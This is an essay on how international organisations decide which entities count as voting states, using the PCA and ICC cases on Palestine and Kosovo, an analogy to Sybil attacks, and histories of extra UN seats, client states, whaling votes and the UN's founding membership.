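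Kosovo's case took longer. On 4 January 2016, the day before its accession was due to take effect, the Council decided to keep it under review. On 13 June it withdrew that decision by 41 votes to 24. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's notice, Kosovo "is considered to have become" a member on 5 January, the date originally set.

In both votes, the Council let the depositary's procedure stand, without itself admitting Palestine or Kosovo or having to say that either was a state. Zyberi had argued before the votes that the Council could do little else, because the 1907 convention gives it power only over "questions of administration", which in his view don't include suspending or removing a member.

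The results don't depend on disputed voters. By June 2016 Palestine was a member, and Kosovo could claim to be one. If both voted for Kosovo, removing them changes the vote from 41 to 24 to 39 to 24. Under a simple majority rule, a tie with the original 41 votes would have required 17 more opponents.

The size of the required majority would have mattered a great deal. With 65 votes cast, a two-thirds majority would have taken 44 votes, and Kosovo's supporters had only 41. Its opponents had far fewer than 44 too. Under a two-thirds rule, a motion to admit Kosovo and a motion to exclude it would both have failed, so the outcome would have depended on which motion the chair put to the vote.

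The objectors disagreed with the procedure itself. Maria Zakharova, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, complained that Kosovo's supporters had used their "numerical advantage" even though Article 94 of the convention required consensus (UNMIK, *Russia reacts to decision to allow Kosovo to join PCA*, 2016). Article 94 is less clear than she suggested, because it leaves the conditions for new members to a later agreement among existing members.

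Zyberi traces this gap to a conference in 1899, where the drafters considered three proposals. One would have let any power join by simple declaration, another would have required the consent of all the parties (counting silence as consent), and the third would have required the consent of a majority. The drafters could not agree, so they left the matter for later, and the drafters of 1907 did the same.

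The United States argued that the parties had since settled who else could join. Its objection to Palestine joining, which the Dutch government's *Verdrag voor de vreedzame beslechting van internationale geschillen* reproduces, started with the powers invited to the 1907 peace conference. In 1960 the Council had agreed to invite UN members that weren't yet taking part. Palestine was in neither group, so the United States concluded that it could not join.

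Zyberi replies that UN membership was never essential. In 1961 the United States itself proposed inviting members of the UN's specialised agencies, and the Soviet Union proposed inviting all states. Both later withdrew their proposals, which seems to help the American argument of 2015 at least as much as his, since the list of 1960 then stayed as it was. He is on firmer ground when he points out that some states had joined simply by notifying the Dutch government, without anyone's approval. He also calls the overall practice "varied and inconclusive", which is fair. (If the American proposal of 1961 had succeeded, Palestine and Kosovo would both have qualified.)

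The votes settled who could sit on the Council but not which states had treaty relations with each other. After the June vote, Spain declared that the convention didn't bind it towards Kosovo, and called the decision a precedent that could be "very harmful". Moldova made a similar declaration when it joined in July 2025, according to the Dutch government's *Convention for the pacific settlement of international disputes*, which still lists both Palestine and Kosovo as parties.

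### The International Criminal Court's ruling on Palestine

The margin test doesn't help when a decision depends on the status of a single entity. The ICC, for example, can investigate crimes committed on the territory of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction. Palestine joined the Court in 2015, but if it wasn't a state, the Court arguably had no jurisdiction over crimes committed there, regardless of how many other members the Court had. The Prosecutor asked the Court's judges to rule on its jurisdiction before she opened an investigation.

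On 5 February 2021 a chamber of three International Criminal Court (ICC) judges decided by two to one that the Court had jurisdiction over Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem. Article 12 of the Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, refers to "the State on the territory of which" a crime occurred. The ICC's *Questions and Answers on the Decision* (2021) explains that the judges read this phrase in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and took it to mean a state that is a party to the Statute. Palestine qualified because it was a party.

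The judges declined to decide whether Palestine was a state under general international law, and said they had no authority to make a finding on statehood that would bind everyone else. They also said they could not review the outcome of the procedure by which Palestine had joined. According to the copy of the press release on the Human Rights Voices website, Palestine therefore had the right to be treated like any other party in carrying out the Statute.

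The judges ruled that the Court had jurisdiction, although the Czech Republic, Austria, Australia, Hungary, Germany, Brazil and Uganda had argued against it (ICC, 2021). None of these governments had challenged Palestine's accession before the Court's Assembly. Germany argued that the Court had to decide for itself whether Palestine was a state, because neither the depositary nor the Assembly could settle the question. In Germany's view, Palestine did not meet the criteria for statehood (Talmon, 2021).

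Péter Kovács, the judge in the minority, agreed that the chamber could answer the Prosecutor's question, but he thought the majority's answer had "no legal basis in the Rome Statute" and called its reasoning "acrobatics". thinc.'s *The ICC’s controversial ruling on Palestine pushing the boundaries of law* (2021) quotes these passages with approval. An annex to his opinion, Kovács (2021), collects statements in which Palestinian leaders described their state as an "aim to achieve". He would still have allowed the Court some jurisdiction, but in parts of the West Bank he would have made it subject to the Oslo Accords, the 1990s agreements that limited Palestinian powers there.

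His complaint about the reasoning has some force. The Rome Statute is open to "all States", so a party is supposed to be a state already, and the majority then treated being a party as enough to make Palestine a "State" for Article 12. The Secretary-General had relied on the General Assembly's 2012 vote to accept Palestine's accession, but that vote didn't commit anyone to recognising Palestine, so nobody ever had to judge whether Palestine met the criteria for statehood.

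Germany's alternative would have required three judges to decide whether Palestine is a state, one of the most contested questions in international politics. A finding that it wasn't would also have cast doubt on everything Palestine had already done as a party, including its ratification of the aggression amendments. The majority's approach is easier to defend as a rule about membership. If the parties have let an entity in and taken on obligations towards it, a court can hold them to that without deciding whether the entity is a state for other purposes.

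After the ruling, Israel challenged the Court's jurisdiction, and in April 2025 the appeals judges ordered the lower chamber to consider the substance of that challenge.

### Requiring a result to hold on every plausible list

The margin test could become a rule that a decision stands only if it would be the same on every plausible list of voters. Some philosophers treat vague words similarly, counting "he is tall" as true if it is true wherever one might sensibly draw the line between tall and not tall.

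The rule's main attraction is that governments can accept a result without agreeing on who the voters are. A government that denies Palestine is a state can still accept that the aggression amendments had enough ratifications by the end of September 2016. The rule would also stop disputes from spreading. Suppose a new state is admitted only because of two disputed voters. Anyone who rejects those two can then reject the new state as well, so the next vote has three disputed voters. This can't happen if an admission stands only when it holds on every list.

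The rule also makes deadlock more likely, by an amount that depends on d. With 190 undisputed voters and a two-thirds threshold, five disputed voters raise the number of undisputed votes that guarantees a pass from 127 to 130, an increase most organisations could accept. With 20 disputed voters the number is 140, and with 50 it is 160. With 95 it is 190, so a single undisputed opponent would put the result in doubt. These are worst cases, because they assume that every disputed voter votes against.

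If a proposal passes on some lists and fails on others, counting it as rejected favours whoever prefers the status quo, including the opponents of Kosovo and Palestine. The alternative is to treat the result as undecided, but then somebody has to say what happens in the meantime. Kosovo spent more than five months under review at the PCA, and an applicant with less support could wait much longer.

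The more serious problem is that the rule gives governments an incentive to start disputes. Suppose 190 undisputed states vote 130 to 60, which is enough for two-thirds. The losing side then claims that eleven of the states that voted yes aren't really states. If this view counts as plausible under the rule, the vote must also be counted on a list without them. That count is 119 to 60, one short of the 120 needed, so the proposal fails.

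The winning side could dispute some of the 60 in return, but the decision would still have to pass on the list that includes them. Disputing a voter can therefore block a decision but can never help to pass one. A hostile government could also block a decision by sponsoring new claimants to statehood that vote no, as long as they were plausible enough to appear on some list, though that might be harder than disputing existing states.

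Governments already gain from disputing whether a voter counts as a state. After Kosovo joined the World Customs Organization in 2017, Serbia's foreign ministry, customs service and office for Kosovo jointly contested its membership. According to the Serbian government's *Membership of Kosovo in WCO suspended*, the organisation's council took away Kosovo's vote while a working group considered its status. This is Serbia's own account of its success, and the dispute over Kosovo is genuine. But if the account is right, Serbia removed an opposing vote merely by getting the question of Kosovo's status reopened.

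The rule depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". If one government's refusal to recognise a state were enough, Bhutan's would have made Croatia a disputed voter until 2026. If it took two dozen refusals, Israel would still be disputed but Croatia would not. Requiring more refusals makes disputes harder to manufacture, but somebody has to set the number and decide whose refusals count, so deciding which states are disputed is as circular as deciding which are states.

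It would help to fix the list of disputed voters well before anyone knows what the next vote will be about. Governments could still dispute their rivals' statehood, but they could not wait for a result and then pick the eleven states whose removal would overturn it.

A milder version is probably better for most purposes. Whoever counts the votes would use one official list and announce both the result and whether the disputed voters could have changed it. If they could have, a second vote would follow after a set period. Most decisions would go through on the first vote, and starting a dispute would at most delay a decision. This still requires an official list, but its exact contents would matter less.

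## Can a country gain votes by creating new states?

A government that expects to lose a vote among states could try to add voters it controls. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack: creating extra participants to gain influence in a system that counts them. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman with many personalities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) brought it into computing with a study of peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers share work without a central server. Such a network might protect a file by keeping copies on five computers. If one hostile computer is posing as all five, its owner can destroy every copy.

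### What Douceur proved

Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual computers, from identities, the names they use with each other. An honest entity presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present many. In his model, every message arrives and nobody can jam anybody else's, which makes defence easier than in a real network. A defence that fails in the model is therefore unlikely to do better in a real network.

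With no central authority to vouch for newcomers, a participant has two ways to check them. It can test a newcomer itself, for instance by setting a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve. It can also accept anyone for whom at least q identities that it has already accepted will vouch. Douceur proves four limits on these methods:

- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ten participants, and the same goes for any other ratio.
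- If the tests happen one after another, an attacker can pass as any number of participants, because it can reuse the same computing power each time.
- If q vouchers are enough, q dishonest participants can bring in as many false identities as they like. A smaller group can do the same if it has the resources to pass as q participants to begin with.
- If honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can gain several identities. With 100 honest participants and q = 20, it can show a different identity to each of five groups of 20, and each group will vouch for the one it has seen.

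A network can therefore keep false identities out only if its participants have nearly equal resources, all test every newcomer at the same time, and require more vouchers than there are dishonest participants. Douceur thinks, but does not prove, that no large computer network could meet these conditions.

His remedy is a trusted agency that certifies identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, he offers no way for the agency to ensure that nobody gets two certificates, and in practice someone has to check by hand or in person. States have a further problem, because the nearest thing they have to such an agency is the UN, whose members are the participants themselves.

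### Where states differ from computers

When states vote, the identities are the seats and the entities are the governments that actually decide how each seat votes, so a government that controls three seats has three votes.

Being small would do little to keep a new state from getting a vote. Nauru has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, which has more than 100,000 times as many people. If a state needs only some people, some land and a government, any large country has the resources to create many states that qualify.

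But land is harder to reuse than computing power. A computer that has solved one puzzle can solve the next under another name, while an island that is already one state can't also serve as a second. Territory is like storage space, which Douceur says a tester can keep checking indefinitely. Examining claimants one at a time is therefore much safer with states than with computers. Showing different identities to different groups wouldn't work either, because everyone can look at the same map.

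Foreign ministries also usually know when one government is running another, because they have embassies, spies and newspapers, while Douceur's participants see only messages. But a plain count of acceptances doesn't use this knowledge.

Above all, a state is far harder to create and maintain than a computer account. Somebody has to govern its people and pay its officials. If the land belongs to another country, that country will probably fight for it. A government that uses its own land has to give it up, at least on paper. The new state's leaders may also stop taking orders from the government that created it.

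Douceur's result about vouchers applies best to states. If a new state needs only q acceptances, and q governments on the list always follow the same great power, that power can seat as many new states as it can create.

### Six votes for the British Empire

When the League of Nations began, the British Empire had six seats in its Assembly. Four belonged to Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, which were Dominions, or self-governing countries under the British Crown. The other two belonged to Britain and India. India did not govern itself, and a minister in London chose its delegates.

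In 1919 opponents of the League in the US Senate complained that Britain would outvote America by six to one. President Woodrow Wilson answered that most League decisions needed unanimity, so a single American vote could defeat all six. The Senate narrowly rejected a proposal to give the United States as many votes as the British Empire, but it attached a reservation to the peace treaty. Under the reservation, a League decision would not bind the United States if a member and its dominions or colonies had together cast more than one vote. The treaty fell short of the required two-thirds majority in the Senate in March 1920, and the United States never joined the League.

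The quarrel over votes was only one cause of that defeat. *The Demise of the League of Nations*, a history of colonial membership, lists India's seat among the reasons the United States stayed out. If so, the seat did Britain serious harm.

The Dominions wanted their own seats, largely because of what they had contributed to the war, so votes weren't the only motive for the six seats. Britain also could not always rely on the Dominions. The Irish Free State joined the League in 1923. Éamon de Valera, who had once dismissed the League as a tool of British interests, later became president of its Assembly, while his government took Ireland almost entirely out of the Empire. At the UN's founding conference in 1945, the Dominions were sometimes among Britain's most bitter opponents.

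When Britain separated Burma from India in the 1930s, its officials considered asking for another seat in the League of Nations. Burma had reached the same stage of self-government as India. But the League's founders had let India in, whereas Burma would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly, and the officials feared "the very greatest hostility in Geneva". Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, thought a territory's claim to a seat depended on whether other states had recognised its separate status, not on its size, population or self-government. India had obtained that recognition by signing the Treaty of Versailles. Britain dropped the idea and sent an Englishman to observe the Assembly on Burma's behalf.

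### Three seats for the Soviet Union

During the Second World War, the Soviet government asked for seats for seven of its republics on a planned war crimes commission. British officials replied by quoting the Soviet constitution, under which only the central government could represent the republics abroad. The Soviet ambassador answered that the British Dominions were in the same position. In February 1944 the Soviet government amended the constitution to let the republics conduct their own foreign relations, but kept another article that required them to do so through the central government.

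That August, at talks on the future UN at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington, the Soviet delegation said it might want membership for all sixteen republics. Roosevelt warned Stalin, in a letter reproduced in *America at war!*, that raising this before the organisation was operating would "very definitely imperil the whole project". *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)* records that Stettinius told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, that the suggestion was out of order, and that Gromyko agreed not to mention it again during the talks.

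The Soviet government tried again at the Yalta conference, with a smaller request. On 7 February 1945, according to the Office of the Historian's *Bohlen Minutes*, foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked for seats for "three or at least two" of the republics of Ukraine, White Russia (now Belarus) and Lithuania. He cited their sacrifices in the war and their importance in foreign affairs. According to *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, he also pointed out that Canada and Australia had their own votes despite being parts of the British Empire.

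Roosevelt worried that giving larger nations more than one vote might undermine the principle of one vote for each member. Churchill had "great sympathy" with the request because he was insisting on seats for the Dominions.

The Office of the Historian's *United States Delegation Memorandum* records the objections American officials prepared for the next day. They planned to argue that the republics had not signed the wartime Declaration by United Nations, that the question could wait until the organisation existed, and that the republics weren't sovereign because they did not control their own foreign policy. But the officials knew that India wasn't independent either, so they suggested replying that it had "more of the attributes of separate nationhood". India probably did, but nobody had said how many of those attributes were enough.

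Roosevelt and Churchill soon agreed to support seats for Ukraine and White Russia, which gave the Soviet Union three votes in all. If they had refused, Stalin would probably have blocked seats for India and the Philippines, which was then an American possession. Roosevelt was also concerned about the Senate's reaction, so on 10 February he asked Churchill to accept additional American votes if he needed them "in order to insure parity", according to the copy of the letter in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*. Churchill and Stalin did not object.

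The three leaders kept all of this secret until a New York newspaper uncovered part of it. The White House published a summary on 29 March, and the American government then decided to ask for only one vote, as the Office of the Historian's *Exchange of notes* confirms.

According to the minutes of 7 February, Molotov opened by asking for three or two extra votes. Time's *The Tangled Web* (1945) reports that Roosevelt gave members of Congress a different account, in which Stalin opened by asking for sixteen, Roosevelt countered by asking for one for each of the 48 American states, and Stalin settled for three. The Soviet government seems to have given up on sixteen before the conference.

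The two republics still needed the approval of the founding conference in San Francisco. The American delegation thought it had promised only to vote for their membership, while the Soviet delegation said the promise included seats at the conference, as a document from the Office of the Historian shows. The conference gave the republics both membership and seats. It invited only four states on its own authority: the two republics, Denmark and Argentina, according to the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference*. But the steering committee rejected without a ballot Molotov's attempt to seat the Soviet-backed Polish government, as Papers Past's *N.Z. Supports Russia In* reports.

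British officials doubted that Ukraine, White Russia, the Philippines or India could have met the conditions for new members in Article 4 of the Charter, but these countries didn't have to meet them because they were founding members.

Stalin argued at Yalta that he needed extra votes in the General Assembly to offset Britain's six. Time's writer found this hard to believe, because the Assembly would have so little power, and suspected that Stalin wanted to show neighbouring countries that they could join the Soviet Union and keep their international standing. Stalin may well have had both aims. The two extra seats raised the Soviet share of votes in the 51-member Assembly from about 2% to 6%, which would rarely change the outcome of a vote.

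The two republics voted with Moscow on nearly everything for the next four decades. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, they became independent and kept their seats. In October 2022, Ukraine used the seat Stalin had obtained for it to vote against Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory, while Belarus still voted with Russia.

### States that a stronger power sets up

Japan's army seized Manchuria from China in 1931, and the following year Japan helped set up a state there called Manchukuo, with the last Chinese emperor as its head. Manchukuo had some 30 million people, more than most members of the League of Nations. Japan wanted Manchuria's land, coal and railways, and a buffer against the Soviet Union. Because Japan had signed a treaty in 1922 promising to respect China's territory, a new state that had supposedly broken away by itself was more convenient than an annexation. Japan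 doesn't seem to have been seeking an extra vote in the League.

The League sent a commission under Lord Lytton, which found no genuine independence movement behind the new state. In February 1933, 42 members of the Assembly voted to adopt a report that ruled out recognising Manchukuo, and only Japan voted against. Japan then announced that it was leaving the League, so it ended up with no vote there.

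A few governments recognised Manchukuo later, when doing so mostly showed which side they were on. They included those of El Salvador, Italy and Germany, as well as several that owed their existence to Japan or Germany, such as the Japanese-backed government in Nanjing and those of wartime Slovakia and Croatia.

South Africa's white government created four states out of its own territory: Transkei in 1976, Bophuthatswana in 1977, Venda in 1979 and Ciskei in 1981. These were "homelands" for black South Africans, under a system that left the black majority with about 13% of the country's land. By declaring the homelands independent, the government could strip millions of people of South African citizenship. It presumably also hoped to look like a power giving up its colonies. It can hardly have been seeking votes at the UN, because the General Assembly had refused to seat South Africa's own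 delegates since 1974.

South Africa recognised the four homelands and they recognised one another, but no other UN member recognised any of them. On the day Transkei became independent, the General Assembly declared its independence invalid by 134 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. Two months later the Security Council praised Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds, for refusing to recognise Transkei despite the closure of border posts.

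The homelands complicate the common test of whether the state that lost the territory has consented to its statehood. South Africa consented to Transkei's independence and even insisted on it, but other governments objected that the people concerned had not freely chosen it.

Creating the homelands also took more than a decree. South Africa's government planned ten, but only four became independent. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, who led the Zulu homeland, refused independence. In 1978 Transkei's leader broke off relations with South Africa over a land dispute, although no other UN member recognised his state. South Africa took all four back in 1994, when apartheid ended.

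Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria, a strip of Moldova, broke away by force in the early 1990s, as the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia supported them with troops and money, but it didn't create the conflicts, and local leaders had their own reasons for wanting independence. The three recognise one another. They also shared mutual recognition with Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian region of Azerbaijan, until Azerbaijan captured it in 2023.

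If Russia wanted these territories for their votes, it was slow to recognise them. It recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia only in 2008 and has never recognised Transnistria. None of the three has come close to UN membership, which the United States, the United Kingdom and France could each veto.

Donetsk and Luhansk are the clearest evidence that votes weren't the motive. Separatists with Russian support proclaimed the two republics in eastern Ukraine in 2014. South Ossetia recognised them that year, but Russia waited until 21 February 2022, three days before its full invasion of Ukraine. Recognition let Russia sign treaties of mutual assistance with them and claim that it was defending allies. Syria and North Korea recognised them that summer. On 30 September, just over seven months after recognising them, Russia announced that it was annexing both, whereas a government seeking votes would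 have kept them separate.

### Why mutual recognition proves little

If each homeland counted as a state, the homelands could truthfully say that several states recognised them. As the voting model showed, a group whose members all recognise each other can reach a required number of recognitions without outside support. If members can't count their own votes for themselves, the group needs q + 1 members to meet a threshold of q.

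South Africa and its four homelands would have met a threshold of four by recognizing one another. Abkhazia, South Ossetia, Transnistria and Nagorno-Karabakh would have met a threshold of three before 2023, without counting Russia. A group would need 31 members to meet a threshold of 30.

Undisputed states also hold their places because they accept one another, so counting acceptances can't distinguish 31 long-established countries from 31 territories that all take orders from the same capital. The relevant difference is that the established countries make their own decisions.

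Counting only acceptances from states already on the list is one way to stop a group of outsiders from voting itself in. A client state then needs q supporters that already have votes. But if a great power has q dependable supporters, those same governments can vouch for one client after another, so the clients don't need to vouch for each other. This is Douceur's result about vouchers.

Until Nauru withdrew its recognition in July 2026, five UN members, including Russia, recognised both Abkhazia and South Ossetia. With a threshold of five, they could in theory have admitted any number of further territories, but only two of them, Russia and Syria, formally recognised Donetsk and Luhansk.

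### Recruiting or paying existing states

A government can also seek support from existing states. Those states have their own separate governments and seats, so this isn't a Sybil attack, but it can have the same effect on a vote.

The best-known example is the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits for whales under a 1946 treaty. Any government can join by notifying the United States, the treaty's depositary, and even landlocked countries have done so. Changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

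Opponents of whaling encouraged new members to join the International Whaling Commission in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the membership roughly doubled. In 1982 the Commission voted to halt commercial whaling, by 25 to 7 with five abstentions. The motion needed three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, which was 24. If five of the governments in favour had stayed out of the Commission, the vote would have been 20 to 7, one short of the 21 needed.

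Japan's government later built support for commercial whaling, partly among small Caribbean and Pacific countries that received its fisheries aid. It denied buying votes. In 2006 its side won a declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that the halt on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. Lifting the halt would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, so commercial whaling stayed banned under the treaty. Japan left the Commission in 2019.

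Both sides in the whaling dispute gained votes by recruiting existing states, without creating new ones. Each recruit could vote as soon as it joined, and no member could object that it wasn't a state.

Paying a government to recognise a particular claimant is different from paying it to join an organisation. When Nauru recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia in 2009, press reports linked the decision to a request for $50 million in Russian aid. Nauru had switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 2002 and back in 2005, with similar reports about money each time. It switched to Beijing again in 2024. Governments rarely publish such deals, so the sums are uncertain, but the switches are hard to explain as changes of opinion about who governs China.

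Thirty acceptances at $50 million each would cost $1.5 billion, which a large country could easily afford. But even with Russia's money, the number of UN members recognising Abkhazia never rose above seven, including Tuvalu and Vanuatu. Most governments evidently wouldn't sell recognition at that price, or they feared losing more from the other side. Bought recognition also may not last, as when Nauru withdrew its recognition of Abkhazia in 2026.

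### Would a recognition quorum strengthen the motive?

Countries have gained votes for their own parts or dependencies on a large scale only twice, in 1919 and 1945. Both times, the founders of a new organisation were still bargaining over who would belong to it. None of the ten dependent states described above, from Manchukuo to Luhansk, ever had a vote in the League or the UN.

The powers behind these states mostly wanted land, security or a way to get rid of unwanted citizens, so their failure to gain votes doesn't show that a determined attempt would fail. They also had little reason to seek votes, because no general rule grants statehood after a set number of recognitions, and a thirteenth recognition therefore matters about as much as a twelfth. Under a quorum of 30, the thirtieth would matter far more than the twenty-ninth, and a government one or two short would have a strong reason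 to find or create another supporter.

In most votes, a government with money to spend would still do better to spend it on winning over existing states than on creating new ones. Suppose 190 states vote and a proposal needs two-thirds, but only 120 are in favour. Its supporters could win by persuading seven opponents to switch or by adding 20 new states, for a result of 140 out of 210. Blocking a proposal takes fewer new states. If 130 of the 190 are in favour, opponents can defeat it by adding six new states or by persuading four governments to switch.

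A count threshold changes this comparison. A claimant with 28 acceptances that needs 30 has to find two more, and they can come from new states or old ones. Votes against the claimant no longer affect the result. The 134 votes against Transkei in 1976 showed clear worldwide opposition, but under a bare quorum of 30 they would not have mattered if thirty governments had recognised it. Only one did. A superpower with thirty loyal allies could have had a client state accepted even if every other state objected.

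The easiest way for a country to create another voting state is probably to divide its own territory, as the Soviet government proposed to do with its sixteen republics. That took only a constitutional amendment, and Moscow expected to go on controlling the republics' foreign policy. Conquering a neighbour's territory is much harder, and a vote is unlikely to justify it, so a quorum would add little to the reasons for conquest. A quorum might still affect what a conqueror does afterwards. If Donetsk and Luhansk had each come with a vote that mattered, Russia would have had some reason to leave them nominally independent.

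If votes became more valuable, other governments would also be more careful about which states they accept. They have refused client states before, as the League of Nations did with Manchukuo. But they can refuse only once they have votes of their own. While the founders are still drawing up the list of states, a great power can demand extra seats as a condition of joining. A government that wanted several votes would therefore do best to ask for them before the quorum came into force, as Molotov did.

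## Who could fix the list of voters?

If a vote of states can't produce its own first list of voters, something else has to. Founders could write a first list and let its members change it. A judge could apply criteria to each claimant. Or everyone could defer to a few trusted states and give a claimant a vote once those states have recognised it.

### The UN's founding list

The UN's list began as a list of allies. On 1 January 1942, 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations, a pledge to fight the Axis powers together, and 21 more had signed by March 1945. At Yalta, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed to invite every country that had signed the declaration by 8 February 1945, according to The National Archives' *Yalta Conference*. Any "Associated Nation" could also come if it declared war on the common enemy by 1 March. The *Protocol of Proceedings of Crimea Conference*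 defines this term as eight particular countries and Turkey.

The deadline set off a rush. Time wrote that seats were in high demand and that Turkey's government was open about why it was declaring war. The dates in the United Nations' *Article 3*, a study of that part of the Charter, show that ten governments signed the Declaration between 11 February and 1 March, with Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and Syria signing on the last day. The Yalta definition covered only nine countries, so the sponsors had already begun to relax their own rule.

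The rule tested loyalty to the alliance and had little to do with statehood. Sweden and Switzerland were undoubtedly states, but they got no invitation because they had stayed neutral. India was invited as an original signatory of the Declaration, although Britain still governed it. Because invitations depended on signature, nobody had to decide whether India was a state. *Argentina and Conference* (1945), in New Zealand's Evening Star, reported Molotov as saying in San Francisco that his government had accepted India to oblige the British, and the Philippines to oblige the Americans, although neither was independent.

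Poland had also signed the Declaration, and its statehood wasn't in doubt, but the allies disagreed about its government. Stettinius, by then the American secretary of state, said that Poland "of right should be at San Francisco", but he refused to invite the Soviet-backed government in Warsaw, as *Polish Delegates To San Francisco* reports. He wanted to wait for the new coalition government that the leaders had agreed on at Yalta.

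The conference met without Poland, but the Charter left a way in. Under Article 3, a state became an original member by signing and ratifying the Charter if it had attended the conference or had earlier signed the 1942 Declaration. Every other signatory of the Declaration attended, so the second route was of use only to Poland. A new Polish government took office in late June, and Poland signed on 15 October as the 51st original member. (The United Nations account of the conference counts Poland among the 46 countries first invited. That can't be right, because 45 of them plus the four that the conference added would make 49 delegations, and there were fifty.)

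Argentina was a state with a recognised government, but it had missed the deadline for declaring war. The other American republics wanted it invited, while Molotov called it a friend of the enemy. He argued that if Poland's Warsaw government had to stay away because it was unrepresentative, so should Argentina's, and that if being representative didn't matter, nobody had grounds to keep Warsaw out. He also pointed out that the sponsors had been unanimous on every earlier invitation.

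He lost at each stage. The executive committee supported Argentina by 9 votes to 3 and the steering committee by 29 to 5, according to the Evening Star. The full conference refused to delay the decision by 28 to 7, then issued the invitation by 31 to 4. Stettinius said that Argentina had met the conditions set by a conference of American states at Chapultepec, in Mexico. That may have been true, but the conditions set at Yalta were different. By this point the countries on the first list were already voting on additions to it, under rules they were partly making up as they went.

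Syngman Rhee, the envoy of a Korean provisional government in exile, protested that the conference had admitted Argentina, Ukraine and White Russia but not Korea, which was still under Japanese rule. The two Korean states formed after the war did not get UN seats until 1991.

### What later members owe to the first list

If the members of the founding list, L₀, admit a newcomer under the agreed rule, the result is a new list, L₁. The members of L₁ can then admit another, which gives L₂, and so on. Anyone who accepts both L₀ and the rule has to accept every later list as the official one, even if they think some of the admissions were unwise. Each later list gets its authority from the one before it, but L₀ has no earlier list to get authority from.

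This also settles which of several self-confirming lists is in force. In the example of the thirteen entities, if the founding list names ten, those ten remain the voters, but their being on the list gives the other three no reason to think the founders chose correctly.

Doubts about whether a founder was a state could in principle extend to every state it helped to admit, but one vote rarely decided an admission. The doubts have also faded as the founders in question became independent, the Philippines in 1946, India in 1947, and the two Soviet republics in 1991.

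The exclusions are harder to excuse. Only four of the 51 original members were African (Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa), and a white minority ruled South Africa. Most of the continent had no say in who joined, how others would be admitted or which powers got a veto. If only those on a list can change it, people the founders left out have to ask the founders to let them in.

Defenders of the UN's list can point to its later growth. Seventeen countries joined in 1960 alone, most of them former colonies in Africa, and admissions under Article 4 have since brought the membership to 193. Under the two-thirds rule, the 51 founders could have blocked any newcomer until 1980 by all voting together, but they never did.

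This is a good answer to the charge that a founding list has to stay closed. It works less well for claimants whose independence a powerful state opposes. Most of the colonies that joined had their former rulers' agreement by the time they applied. Under the same rule, Palestine and Kosovo have many supporters but can't get past the veto. The veto also held up states that nobody seriously disputed. Only nine countries joined between 1946 and 1954, because the two sides in the Cold War kept blocking each other's candidates. Sixteen then joined at once under a deal in 1955.

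New members have never been able to vote the veto away, because amending the Charter requires all five permanent members to ratify the change. So although the founders lost their majority as the UN grew, the five kept their special powers. People drawing up a founding list today could avoid much of this by giving the founders no power that later members lack, though great powers might not join on those terms.

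### A duty to recognise

When members choose new members, governments with interests at stake decide each case. Hersch Lauterpacht, a professor of international law at Cambridge, wanted law to govern the decision instead. In *Recognition of States in International Law*, Lauterpacht (1944) argues that a community that meets the legal conditions for statehood has a right to recognition, and that existing states have a duty to grant it. On his account, existing states act as officials of international law because there is no better body to do so. When they recognise a newcomer, they declare that it meets the conditions, and this declaration gives it the legal rights of a state.

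Lauterpacht's best evidence is that almost all lawyers agreed a government wrongs the parent state if it recognises a breakaway territory while the war for independence is still undecided. He thought that if the law forbids recognition before a territory meets the conditions for statehood, it can hardly leave governments free to do as they like once the territory meets them.

In *Critical Remarks on Lauterpacht's "Recognition in International Law"*, Kunz (1950) replied that existing law contained no such duty. Kunz had written his own book on recognition in 1928 and was reviewing the book in which Lauterpacht expanded his argument. He compared recognition to voting, which can be a right without being a duty, even when the law punishes people who vote illegally. Likewise, a ban on early recognition doesn't imply a duty to recognise on time.

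Kunz also complained that Lauterpacht treated British and American practice as the practice of all states, and that even those two states' practice didn't support him. The United States recognised Israel within hours of its declaration of independence, while Britain refused, saying Israel didn't meet the basic criteria. The two decisions can hardly both be impartial findings on the same facts. When Syria criticised the American decision, the American delegate Warren Austin answered that no country on earth could question his government's right to make it.

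Kunz was probably right about the law of his time. Lauterpacht himself admitted that no clear and uniform practice supported him, and Rich (1993) concludes in *Recognition of States* that the break-up of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union made the idea of a legal duty even less tenable. But Kunz's objection matters less to someone designing a quorum, because the founding states could write the duty into their treaty.

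They would then need somebody to enforce it. Lauterpacht knew a government can't easily act as an impartial official and look after its own interests at the same time, so he proposed handing recognition to an international organ, which would decide by "an appropriate majority". He preferred a political body, modelled on the League's Council or Assembly, to a court because he thought recognition, especially after a revolt, was too political for judges. Judges could still advise on points of law, and perhaps award compensation to a new state harmed by an arbitrary delay.

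Lauterpacht's remedy is itself a recognition quorum, so it raises the same question of who votes. He proposed an organisation that every state would have to join and none could leave. This would prevent disputes over who had joined, but somebody would still need to know which entities were states to make them all join. Kunz thought the proposal had "little chance" because the United States usually kept out of joint recognitions.

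### Judging the Yugoslav republics

The nearest thing to a neutral judge of statehood was the Badinter Commission, which sat in Paris in the early 1990s. In August 1991, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, called a peace conference and attached a panel of five senior judges to it. The panel took its common name from its president, Robert Badinter, who headed France's Constitutional Council. Craven (1996), in *The European Community Arbitration Commission on Yugoslavia*, notes that no treaty created it and that its opinions were not binding.

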